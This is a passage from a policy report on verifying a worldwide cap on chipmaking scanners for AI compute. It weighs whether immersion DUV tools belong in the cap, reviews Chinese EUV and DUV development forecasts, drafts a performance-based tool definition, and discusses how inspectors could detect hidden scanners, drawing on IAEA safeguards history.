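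Another reason to include immersion scanners in a worldwide cap has little to do with China. Fabs that already have EUV scanners could make more wafers by moving only their easiest EUV layers to immersion. Moving four of the 20 layers, as in the earlier example, would let the world's EUV fleet make 25 per cent more 3-nanometre wafers, or up to 11.6 million a year instead of 9.3 million. Exposing each of those four layers two or three times would occupy about 100 immersion scanners, fewer than ASML sells in a year.

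Immersion scanners would add much less if they were used for 7-nanometre chips instead. A tenth of the world's immersion scanners, or 130 machines, could print about 2.6 million wafers a year. If each wafer provided a sixth as much computing power as a 3-nanometre wafer, they would add about 5 per cent to the computing power the EUV fleet could produce. The bigger leak in the cap would therefore be at the fabs of TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

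### The case against

Immersion scanners make chips that the agreement has no reason to restrict. Cars and household appliances use large numbers of older chips, and carmakers had to stop production lines in 2021 when they could not get enough. Leading-edge fabs also need DUV machines for most of their layers. A tight limit on immersion scanners could cause shortages in industries that don't buy AI chips.

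Inspectors would also have many more machines to watch, in many more fabs. They could no longer rely on ASML's records alone, since Nikon makes immersion scanners in Japan and Chinese firms are starting to. But the other makers are small, which limits the problem. Low and colleagues put ASML's share of the immersion market at 98.7 per cent, though the American Enterprise Institute puts it at 90. The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage* reports that China planned to build only five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027.

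Covering immersion scanners would cost suppliers considerable revenue. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang, and none of that comes from EUV scanners. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* reports that the Dutch government is already resisting American limits on immersion sales. The government would probably want compensation before it agreed to stricter ones.

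Covering immersion scanners would also require China to declare some 343 scanners and open the fabs that use them. Taiwan and South Korea would find that fairer than a cap on EUV alone, but Beijing would have one more reason to refuse the agreement.

### Three possible scopes

The parties could cap EUV scanners only, add the most precise immersion models (the NXT:2000i and newer), or add all immersion scanners. For each option, the table shows the leakage (the extra computing power that fabs could get from uncapped passes) as a percentage of the computing power that the EUV fleet could produce. It assumes that a third of the world's immersion scanners are NXT:2000i or newer. It also assumes that the less precise models could replace EUV on three layers instead of four and would waste a fifth more of the 7-nanometre chips.

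| Scope | Scanners to register | First inspection, at four a day | Leakage from installed machines | Leakage added by each year's new immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV only | 314 | 80 days | up to 30% | up to 5 points |
| EUV and the NXT:2000i and newer | about 750 | 190 days | about 20% | up to 4 points |
| EUV and all immersion | about 1,600 | 400 days | up to 30% if inspectors only count passes; perhaps 5% if they check what the scanners print | none beyond the agreed deliveries |

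These are rough upper estimates, because fabs would also need more etching machines, cleanroom space and memory. More sites would require more repeat inspections. If EUV scanners are at 30 sites and including immersion scanners raises the total to 120, inspectors would need 275 random visits a year instead of 68 to give each site a 90 per cent chance of at least one visit.

The middle option is the least attractive. It more than doubles the number of machines to monitor but leaves out the 1980i series, which chipmakers would then buy instead. Lowering the threshold to include the NXT:1970i would close that gap, but it would cover most of China's immersion fleet, since 270 of the 343 machines there can make 7-nanometre chips. The agreement would then be nearly as burdensome as one with the widest scope.

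Registering every immersion scanner would not be enough either, because a fab could stay within its total number of passes while moving some of them from 28-nanometre chips to 7-nanometre ones, leaving carmakers short of chips. Inspectors could detect this by comparing the number of passes with the number of finished wafers, because a 7-nanometre wafer needs about 60 immersion passes and a 28-nanometre wafer needs far fewer. They could also buy chips and examine them under a microscope, as Ahmad and Wagner did with the Kirin 9030.

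The largest leak, in which fabs with EUV scanners move layers to immersion, has a simpler remedy. Inspectors would already be at these fabs and could count finished leading-edge wafers as well as EUV passes. If the agreement limited both, a fab would gain nothing by moving layers, and the parties would not have to count immersion passes anywhere else. The remaining leak would be 7-nanometre chips made entirely with immersion. It starts at about 5 per cent but could reach 28 per cent after five years if every new immersion scanner were used to make them.

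To slow that growth, the parties could register immersion scanners from the NXT:1970i upwards and limit new deliveries, while leaving makers of older chips enough room to replace machines and expand. They could reserve detailed inspections for fabs equipped to make 7-nanometre chips. China would still have to open some fabs to inspectors, but not every factory that makes chips for cars and washing machines.

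## Lithography tools built outside ASML

A registry based on ASML's records would miss any scanner that somebody else built. No other company sells an EUV scanner, but China is trying to build one, and in 2026 it began producing its own immersion DUV scanners. Companies in Japan and the United States are also working on tools that could print patterns as fine as EUV's by other means. How much these tools would weaken a cap depends on when they can print chips in quantity and whether the agreement's wording covers them.

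### China's prototype EUV machine

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to the investigation, reprinted in Daily Sabah as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers, some working under false names, finished the prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's scanners. It fills nearly an entire factory floor because the team could not make it as small as ASML's machine and built it many times larger to get more power.

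The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that hid the buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk, and earn a bonus when they succeed.

The machine generates EUV light, and a research institute in Changchun fed that light into its optical system. The machine had not made any working chips by the time of the report. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* says that it had not even exposed a wafer, and Trivium China's *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025) describes it as only a light source. The main obstacle is the optics, since the team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss. Software is another obstacle, and Tom's Hardware's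 *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* notes that ASML's hardware runs on proprietary code that is not publicly available.

The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Both dates are for the first working chips, and a machine that a fab can run every day could take years longer.

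### What a 15-watt light source could do

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) quotes the company's product page, which lists a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running. The machine at the fair may not have been the model on the page. Langdao says 90 per cent of the parts are Chinese, and its staff expected mass production in three to five years.

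ASML's current sources produce about 600 watts, 40 times as much. The table shows what a complete scanner could do with weaker sources if its throughput were proportional to source power. It starts from Patel's 75 passes an hour for an ASML scanner and assumes 90 per cent availability throughout.

| EUV power | Who has reached it | Passes an hour | Passes a year | 3-nanometre wafers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
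| 15 watts | Langdao Silex, 2026 | 1.9 | 14,800 | 740 |
| 100 watts | Harbin Institute of Technology, in the laboratory | 12.5 | 98,500 | 4,900 |
| 250 watts | ASML, 2018 | 31 | 246,000 | 12,300 |
| 600 watts | ASML, today | 75 | 591,000 | 29,600 |

The calculation slightly underestimates the output of a scanner with the weakest source, because the time needed to move and align a wafer does not depend on the source's power. If those steps take 10 of the 48 seconds that an ASML scanner spends on each pass, a 15-watt scanner could make about 18,500 passes a year. That figure assumes the scanner runs 90 per cent of the time, and the 100 hours of continuous running shown so far are far too few to establish that it can.

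Langdao already turns laser power into EUV light about as efficiently as ASML does. It gets 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser, and ASML gets roughly 600 from a 40,000-watt one, a ratio of 1.5 per cent for both. Langdao's true ratio is lower if it measures its light at the plasma instead of after the collector. Its problem is scale, because a laser 40 times stronger produces far more heat and tin debris, and the source has to survive both for months. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports that the company is developing a high-power version.

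Turning even a 600-watt source into a scanner would require the other mirrors, the mask and wafer stages, and software to run everything together. Japan's experience shows how hard this is. *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022) describes a source from the Japanese company Gigaphoton that ran at around 125 watts, and briefly at just under 300, which is up to 20 times Langdao's output. No Japanese company has turned it into a commercial EUV scanner.

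A weak source can be useful for inspecting masks, which needs much less light than printing. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, says that the Korean company Esol, which makes EUV sources for inspection, could also claim to have printed a pattern with its own source. He adds that this would mean little for chip production. He suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless.

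### China's own immersion scanners

China is further along with immersion DUV than with EUV. In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had begun producing immersion scanners. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It took in teams from two older toolmakers, Yuliangsheng, which has ties to Huawei, and the state-backed SMEE.

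Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that fabs were testing them. Reuters had said only that deliveries would come during 2026.

Nobody has published the machine's throughput or overlay. It reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nanometres with multipatterning. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's earlier version to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from the late 2000s. The best documented overlay figure for a recent Chinese scanner is 15 nanometres, specified in a government contract that SMEE won in December 2025. That is ten times looser than the 1.5 nanometres at which Dutch licensing began in 2023.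 SMEE's machine is an older type that uses 248-nanometre light, so Aishengna's should be considerably more accurate, as it would need to be for SMIC to use it for multipatterning.

The machines also depend on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that delays there limited the 2026 target to about five machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Zeiss made the projection lenses in the leading Chinese machine, although Zeiss says ASML is its only customer for such optics. The lenses presumably came from existing ASML machines or through a middleman. If toolmakers have to dismantle an old scanner to build a new one, the Chinese fleet does not grow, at least until Chinese companies can make the lenses themselves. By tracking used optics, a scanner registry could then slow Chinese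 toolmaking as well as prevent fraud.

Twenty machines a year would add little to the 343 immersion scanners China already has. For now, the new machines are mainly valuable to Chinese fabs as a fallback in case the MATCH Act or a later law cuts off ASML's machines and servicing.

### When China could have commercial machines

Forecasts of Chinese lithography often concern different milestones, which can make them seem to conflict. A company can build a scanner many years before a fab can use it to make chips at scale. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports the newest forecast, from the investment bank UBS.

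| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project | First working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 (official target 2028) |
| Patel, March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV scanners; pre-commercial EUV scanners | by 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion scanners | 2028–2031 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale 7-nanometre chipmaking with Chinese immersion scanners | 2032–2038 |
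| UBS, September 2026 | EUV scanners | unlikely before 2036 |
| Korean experts, October 2026 | Viable EUV scanner | doubtful before 2036 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale 5-nanometre chipmaking with Chinese EUV scanners | 2037–2044 |

Low and colleagues explain their reasoning most fully. They measured how long ASML and its customers took to cover the same ground and added that time to a Chinese starting date. For EUV they did this in two ways:

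- Commercial development began in 1997, when an American consortium formed, and TSMC started 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020, which makes 23 years. If China's effort began in 2015, when Beijing made EUV a national goal, the same interval ends in 2038. If it began in earnest in 2021, when Huawei took a central role, it ends in 2044.
- The Shenzhen prototype resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5-nanometre production. Counting from 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

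One forecast for immersion DUV treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as comparable to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to produce a scanner capable of 7-nanometre work, and TSMC began 7-nanometre production three years after that. Applied to China, the same intervals give a range of 2033 to 2036. Counting from the origins of the Chinese DUV industry instead gives 2032 to 2038. The forecast centres on the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV.

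One company's history is weak evidence for such a forecast, and China's circumstances make the work easier than ASML's in some ways and harder in others. ASML spent years on dead ends that Chinese engineers can skip, such as a source that used xenon instead of tin. They also have former ASML employees to guide them, salvaged parts to study and a government that will pay without expecting a profit. But ASML could rely on Zeiss and TRUMPF, which already led the world in their fields, and on TSMC, Intel and Samsung to test its machines. China's suppliers and fabs have much less experience. Chinese companies make less than 1 per cent of the photoresist that the country's fabs use even for the older DUV machines, and they have barely begun work on photoresist for EUV.

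AI could also speed up the work, though the size of the speedup can't be estimated from ASML's history. Low and colleagues think coding agents could already help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV scanner, but that polishing mirrors and testing materials would still require physical experiments.

ASML took 12 to 14 years to go from prototype to mass production. If China moves one and a half times as fast, it will reach mass production in 2033 or 2034. If it moves twice as fast, it will do so in 2031 or 2032. A commercial Chinese EUV scanner therefore looks very unlikely before 2030 but plausible in the early 2030s.

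Patel's forecast is compatible with these dates. ASML spent 13 years at the pre-commercial stage, so China could have a pre-commercial EUV scanner in 2030 and still not reach mass production until the late 2030s. UBS's forecast is harder to interpret because it places China's capabilities roughly where ASML's were in 2004, three years further back than Low and colleagues do, yet expects high-volume immersion scanners by 2031. UBS probably means that a factory could produce many machines by then, whether or not those machines could make 7-nanometre chips. For EUV, its comparison suggests mass production in about 2041, since ASML's customers began mass production 15 years after 2004.

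### Does the July news change the DUV forecast?

Low and colleagues published their forecast five weeks before the news about Aishengna, so the news is a useful early test of it. The forecast's milestone is large-scale 7-nanometre production, and five machines being tested for 28-nanometre work are far from that. Analysts at JP Morgan made the same point when ASML's shares fell on the news, stressing yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafers.

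The news could still mean that China is slightly ahead of the forecast. The forecast treats China in 2025 as equivalent to ASML in 2007, so a Chinese machine similar to the NXT:1950i, which ASML first shipped in 2009, would be due in 2027. Aishengna began production in 2026. If its machine matches the NXT:1950i, China is about a year early, and moving the forecast range a year earlier gives 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036.

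Even that adjustment may be premature. SMEE built a prototype 90-nanometre DUV scanner in 2011 but has sold very few of the machines. In 2023, a shareholder announced in a post that the company had developed a 28-nanometre machine, then promptly deleted it. In 2025, Chinese companies supplied only 18 per cent of the lithography equipment that the country's fabs bought, mostly for older chips and packaging.

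The evidence would be better if a Chinese fab bought more of the machines after testing the first ones, or published yields from wafers it had printed with them. If Aishengna delivered close to 20 machines in 2027, that would also suggest it had solved its supply problems. None of this would show that the scanners could make 7-nanometre chips, which requires much better overlay.

### Stamps, X-rays and particle accelerators

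Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into a liquid resist and hardens it with ultraviolet light, so the size of the features depends on the stamp and hardly at all on the wavelength. Canon has sold a nanoimprint machine since 2023 and rates it for lines 14 nanometres wide, nearly as fine as those of a Low-NA EUV scanner. The method is cheap and uses little power. But the stamp touches the wafer, so it can pick up particles and repeat the same defect on every chip, and aligning one stamped layer with another is difficult. Memory chips, which contain spare cells to replace faulty ones, are a more likely first use than AI processors.

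X-ray lithography uses light with a shorter wavelength than EUV. Companies explored it in the 1990s before the industry settled on EUV, and the American start-up Substrate is now trying to revive it with its own complete machine. Low and colleagues consider this more speculative than the other alternatives.

Particle accelerators could replace the tin source. The American company xLight is building a free-electron laser, which produces EUV light by sending a fast beam of electrons through a row of magnets. The US government plans to invest up to $150 million in the company (Van Gerven, *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*, 2025). A prototype should operate in 2028, according to Chanelink, and xLight's slides show later versions reaching 3,000 watts, with one central installation supplying two fabs. Elon Musk has expressed support for the idea in connection with Terafab, according to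 TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (2026). Researchers at Tsinghua University in China are working on a related design that would need an accelerator ring 100 to 150 metres around.

These accelerators would affect a cap differently from a rival scanner. xLight wants to feed its light into ASML's machines, so no new scanner would appear in the registry, but the existing ones could work faster. With five times the light, exposure would take a fifth as long, and the speed of the stages would become the main limit on output.

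### Defining a controlled tool by performance

An agreement covering only ASML's scanners would exempt every machine in this section except those that xLight might supply with light. An agreement covering all machines that use 13.5-nanometre light would include a Chinese EUV scanner but exclude nanoimprint and X-ray tools. It would also include mask inspection machines, which use EUV light but do not print patterns.

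Export controls already offer a partial model. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list covers imprint tools by the size of the features they can make, 45 nanometres or less, whoever makes them. A scanner agreement could go further and define every controlled tool by what it can do:

> A controlled lithography tool is any machine, whoever made it and however it works, that can:
>
> 1. form lines and gaps 25 nanometres wide or narrower in a single printing step;
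> 2. align one layer with another to within 10 nanometres; and
> 3. complete at least 10 passes a day over a 300-millimetre wafer or the same area of smaller ones, alone or together with similar machines at the same site.

The 25-nanometre limit falls between the 13 nanometres that a Low-NA EUV scanner can resolve and the 36 nanometres that an immersion scanner can resolve at best in one exposure. The overlay limit is deliberately loose. Leading-edge chips need overlay of about 3 nanometres, so the agreement would cover a new machine well before it could make them.

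A threshold of ten passes a day would cover a scanner with a 15-watt source, which could make about 40. It would exclude the electron-beam machines that mask shops and universities use, which can draw very fine lines but typically need more than a day to fill a wafer with them. Without the words "together with similar machines", a holder could run 100 tools at nine passes a day each and print more than half as much as an ASML scanner without reaching the threshold.

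| Tool | Covered if the rule names ASML | Covered if the rule names 13.5-nanometre light | Covered by the performance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML EUV scanner | yes | yes | yes |
| Chinese EUV scanner | no | yes | yes |
| Nanoimprint or X-ray tool | no | no | yes, if it meets all three limits |
| EUV mask inspection machine | no | yes | no |
| Electron-beam writer | no | no | no, unless it becomes much faster |
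| Immersion DUV scanner | only if the rule includes DUV | no | no |

A limit on light-source power would be simpler to check but easier to evade. Chanelink's *New EUV lithography technology is introduced* (2024) describes a Japanese two-mirror design that would supposedly need only a 20-watt source. Each mirror absorbs about 30 per cent of the light, so removing four would deliver roughly four times as much light to the wafer from the same source.

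The parties could add a second, looser definition for the immersion scanners they wanted to register, covering, for example, those that print lines of 40 nanometres or narrower with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres or better. That should include ASML's NXT:1970i and later models. Aishengna's machine might meet the definition only after an upgrade, so inspectors would have to measure its overlay.

A maker might keep a tool's speed just below a limit and increase the speed later through software. To prevent this, inspectors would rate each tool at the highest speed its hardware allowed. Makers would also have to declare a new machine when it first printed a pattern on a wafer, because they could otherwise call it a prototype for years. These rules would apply only to machines that inspectors can examine, so they would first have to find any secret ones.

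For listed tools, rated capacity would matter more than the number of machines. Forty scanners with 15-watt sources would print about as much as one from ASML. A delivery cap that counted each of them as a full scanner would give China a good reason to reject the agreement, while a cap on rated capacity would let it build a few weak machines without adding much to the world's output. The parties would need to re-rate the machines regularly, because stronger light sources would raise their capacity. If the sources reached 250 watts, as ASML's had in 2018, the same forty machines could print about as much as seventeen ASML scanners.

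## Finding undeclared scanners

A state could hide EUV capacity in three ways. It could develop its own machine in a laboratory, obtain a diverted ASML scanner, or equip a secret fab with many scanners. A laboratory is the easiest to hide but would print the fewest wafers. A secret fab could seriously undermine a cap, but it would need a large building, steady deliveries and many people.

### How many hidden scanners would matter

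By Patel's figures, adding one gigawatt of AI chips a year takes about 2 million EUV passes, so a state would need about 3.4 hidden scanners working at ASML's pace, or about 1 per cent of the 314 in operation. If it made the memory without EUV, as Micron did with HBM3E, it would need only about two, because the logic wafers take a little over half of the passes.

A gigawatt a year would be a large gain for a country with no other EUV scanners. It corresponds to about 350,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Together they would have nearly three times the computing power of all the 910C processors Huawei could build from the 1.6 million dies it wants in 2026.

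The IAEA has a comparable threshold. It tries to detect the diversion of any "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one weapon. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. According to Baker, critics say a weapon could need only one-eighth to one-half as much material as the IAEA assumes.

A scanner agreement could set its threshold of concern at 2 million hidden passes a year. Counting passes would work better than counting machines, because a state's first home-built scanners would probably be slow. The table uses the earlier estimates of output at different levels of source power.

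| EUV power | Passes a year per scanner | Hidden scanners needed for one gigawatt a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 watts | 14,800 | 135 |
| 100 watts | 98,500 | 20 |
| 250 watts | 246,000 | 8 |
| 600 watts (ASML today) | 591,000 | 3.4 |

Inspectors could safely take several years to find a 15-watt prototype. A single diverted ASML scanner would also be below the yearly threshold, but it could print enough chips for a gigawatt in three and a half years, so inspectors would need to find it much sooner.

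### What would give each one away

| Clue | Laboratory prototype | Diverted ASML scanner | Secret fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for EUV optics and lasers | Useful until local suppliers take over | Spare parts only | Many sets |
| EUV mask blanks and photoresist | Tiny amounts | Regular orders, if it prints chips | Large regular orders |
| Recruitment | Visible years ahead | A few former ASML engineers | A large workforce |
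| Construction and satellite images | Little to see | Little to see in an existing fab | Large cleanroom and cooling plant |
| Electricity and hydrogen | Very little | Up to 1.2 megawatts; 28 tonnes of hydrogen a year | Roughly 10 to 20 megawatts; 56 tonnes of hydrogen or more |
| Informants | Probably the best source | Movers, engineers, parts dealers | Many possible sources |
| Finished chips | None | Possible | Likely, unless the state keeps them hidden |

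The figures for a secret fab assume two scanners making processors only.

### Laboratory prototypes

A prototype that exposed 100 wafers a week would need only about 5 litres of photoresist a year, and its building would look like any other laboratory from above. Inspectors would therefore have to look mainly for the prototype's parts and the people working on it.

Few companies can make EUV mirrors or a sufficiently powerful laser, and an unexplained order for either would stand out. But a buyer can use intermediaries or salvage parts from old machines. The Reuters investigation in Daily Sabah found that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. Foreign sales records also become less useful as local companies learn to make the parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that Langdao's light source has 90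 per cent Chinese content. If that figure is accurate, foreign sales records would reveal little about a machine like it.

Recruitment is harder to conceal. In 2019 China began a drive to hire chip experts working abroad, offering each a signing bonus of at least $420,000. Two ASML employees in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. The Changchun institute that worked on the prototype's optics advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. A team led by Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. The advertisement and the patents were public, and they showed that China was working on EUV, though not that it had built a machine.

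The Shenzhen prototype is the best available test of whether outsiders can find such a project. The team finished it in early 2025, and Reuters revealed it that December, about six years after the government's programme began. Recruits worked under false names, and Huawei kept its chip teams isolated from one another. The project became public because people who knew about it talked to journalists.

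It is not publicly known whether any government had found the laboratory earlier. In April 2025, after the team had finished the prototype, Fouquet said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. ASML either did not know about the machine or did not think it changed that forecast. Dutch intelligence warned the same month that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) cites a China watcher who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. That may be right, but intelligence agencies often keep their findings secret to protect their sources.

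Even the evidence that the laboratory exists comes from anonymous sources, and Asia Times has described its existence as unclear. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His statement about a national effort does not establish that there is a particular machine in Shenzhen.

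If the Reuters account is right, a determined state can hide a prototype for most of a year and perhaps much longer. The parties should expect to miss some prototypes, so a cap should not depend on finding every laboratory.

### Diverted ASML scanners

A diverted scanner would be more urgent than a prototype because it already works. But checks on declared machines should reveal that it is missing, so inspectors would start with its serial number and last known location.

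An EUV scanner would also be awkward to smuggle. According to a primer on chip smuggling republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), a scanner is packed in 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates, while 609 of Nvidia's H100 chips fit in one small freight box. Smugglers could make the shipment less conspicuous by sending it in pieces over several years, labelled as parts for older machines.

To print chips, the new holder would need engineers, replacement collectors and droplet generators. An order for any of these parts from a buyer with no registered scanner would be strong evidence of an undeclared one. The reported use of Zeiss lenses in a Chinese immersion scanner suggests that suppliers' assurances would not be enough.

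A holder who only wanted to copy the scanner would be harder to catch. Engineers could take it apart in a warehouse without using any hydrogen, photoresist or spare parts. Inspectors would have to rely on informants or find the pieces. The scanner would add nothing to the state's chip output, but it might help the state's engineers build others.

### Secret fabs

By Patel's figures, a fab making a gigawatt's worth of processors a year would be small by modern standards, needing to print only about 5,000 wafers a month, most of them at 3 nanometres. But besides secretly buying two EUV scanners, its owner would need DUV scanners to make some 2.75 million passes over the 3-nanometre wafers alone, as well as machines for etching, coating, cleaning and measuring.

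If EUV takes a tenth of the fab's electricity, the whole site would use between 8 and 23 megawatts. The lower figure is based on the average energy per wafer pass and the higher on the scanner's maximum power. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, so the fab could be just large enough to notice. Analysts can also look for waste heat in infrared images, or for a roof where snow does not build up. But these signs would show only that the building used a lot of power, as many ordinary factories do.

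Materials would be more specific evidence. An order for EUV mask blanks or EUV photoresist is a very good sign that a scanner exists, since a fab without EUV has no use for either, although blanks are a poor guide to how much the scanner prints. A country with no declared EUV fabs would have to make the materials itself or get them through a dishonest customer abroad, but a country with declared fabs could hide extra orders among its normal ones.

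Finished chips could also reveal a hidden scanner. Multipatterning often leaves traces, such as the alternating line widths that Ahmad and Wagner measured in SMIC's wiring. If a company with no registered EUV scanner sold chips with similarly fine wiring but no such traces, inspectors would have good reason to investigate. They would need to examine several layers, because careful multipatterning can leave few traces. They might never get a sample if the state used the chips only in its own guarded data centres.

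An undeclared scanner may be easiest to hide in a known fab, where power, gas and wafer deliveries need no explanation. SemiAnalysis reports that two linked SMIC buildings work as one fab but count as two under American rules. Inspectors would need access to the whole site, including neighbouring buildings and any fab that declares only immersion scanners. They should also watch closed fabs. Barnett and colleagues suggest confirming shutdowns with satellite images and electricity monitoring, and the same methods could show that a closed fab had restarted.

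No single method would be reliable, so Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several with different weaknesses. If five independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret fab in a given year, together they would have an 83 per cent chance. The real figure would be lower because the methods are not fully independent. A state that trained its staff in secrecy, disguised its purchases and built underground could weaken all five at once.

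### Could a state hide mass production?

The secrecy in Shenzhen is weak evidence that a state could hide mass production. The laboratory had one machine, made no chips and did not need large deliveries every week. It could stop work for a month without leaving a fab idle. Stanciuc cites Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, who says that bringing Chinese DUV scanners into use takes thousands of vendors and customers working together. A secret EUV fab would need a similar network and would have to keep it secret for years.

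A large workforce does not guarantee an early leak, however. Reuters reports that thousands of engineers worked on the wider Chinese EUV effort. Most of them presumably knew only their own part.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible today. Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". Both judgements are plausible for a fab built from scratch, but less convincing for a few extra scanners in an existing fab, which already has the other machines and trained staff.

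Koopmanschap and Barten also accept that their conclusion weakens as dangerous AI needs less computing power. One hidden ASML scanner could support production of about 103,000 Rubin processors a year. Each has roughly five times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the scanner's weekly output would equal nearly 10,000 H100s. If a state needed 100,000 H100-equivalents for something dangerous, the scanner would have to run undetected for ten weeks. If it needed 10,000, a week would be enough, and even a machine with a 15-watt source could finish in about 40 weeks if it ran reliably. In practice, the fab would need much longer to start production and finish the chips.

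If a violation required fewer chips, a state could also make them with an older process that doesn't use EUV. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to lose track of secret data centres before secret fabs, because a fab is larger than the data centre needed for the same violation. A state might therefore prefer to hide chips it already had.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

Under the ordinary safeguards agreements of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks the nuclear material that states declare. Baker reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities while these agreements applied to them, and that the safeguards were not enough for the IAEA to detect the facilities. Iraq came close to making a weapon. It ran its weapons programme in buildings next to declared facilities, and other countries discovered the programme's full extent only after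 defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

Experts whom Baker cites say the negotiators left this gap because they thought that inspections of undeclared sites would be politically unacceptable, that intelligence agencies would find any secret plants, and that most states would struggle to build all the necessary facilities themselves. That last belief, which resembles today's view of secret chip fabs, was reasonable at first but became outdated, and the agreements were hard to change.

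In the 1990s governments drew up the Additional Protocol, which each state joins separately. It requires states to declare more of their nuclear industry, including factories that make centrifuges but handle no nuclear material. It also lets inspectors visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice, to take environmental samples.

The protocol has had no known major failure but has hardly been tested. Baker counts Iran as the only state to have pursued a weapons programme while applying it, though Iran denies seeking weapons. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three suspected sites there. Even without obvious signs of cheating, the IAEA can take years to reach a conclusion. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

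Inspectors also depend heavily on intelligence agencies. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating what turned out to be secret facilities mainly or entirely because of their tips. In Iraq, it was using special powers from the UN Security Council. Baker finds no case in which the IAEA began such an investigation mainly through its own routine work.

A scanner would be harder to detect after its removal than equipment used to process uranium. That equipment can leave uranium particles in a building, but traces of tin from a scanner would prove little because electronics factories use tin solder. However, a scanner is much harder to remove before inspectors arrive.

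### Powers for a scanner inspectorate

An inspectorate would need powers at least as broad as those in the Additional Protocol:

- **Reports from suppliers.** Makers of EUV optics, high-power drive lasers, mask blanks and EUV photoresist would report every sale, even if they never handled a scanner.
- **Approval of purchases.** Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran needed approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. With a similar rule, an unapproved purchase of EUV optics would be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to prove what the buyer wanted them for.
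- **Challenge inspections.** Inspectors could visit almost any building with 24 hours' notice. At a declared fab they could ask to see a neighbouring building within two hours, as the protocol allows for some nuclear inspections.
- **Interviews and informants.** Inspectors could question engineers in private, and members would have to protect anyone who reported a secret machine. A reward of $10 million would be small compared with the price of a scanner.
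- **Outside evidence.** The inspectorate could receive confidential intelligence, buy satellite images, and buy chips to examine under a microscope.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin gathering intelligence on secret fabs within a year, but estimate that tracking equipment and materials through the supply chain would take one to three years. They suggest that international rules with whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect a covert supply chain. The Shenzhen case supports their emphasis on informants, although the informants in that case spoke only after the machine was working.

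The parties should agree on these powers at the start. Many states have never adopted the Additional Protocol, and a state planning to cheat would be the least likely to accept new inspections later.

### False alarms

Most buildings that raise suspicion would not contain an undeclared scanner. Factories use powerful carbon dioxide lasers to cut metal, many industries use hydrogen, and mask inspection machines also need EUV light.

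Suppose 500 sites could plausibly hide a scanner and one does. Suppose also that a screening method flags 80 per cent of sites that hide a scanner and 5 per cent of those that don't. It would wrongly flag about 25 sites, so even if it also flagged the right one, only about 4 per cent of the flagged sites would be hiding a scanner.

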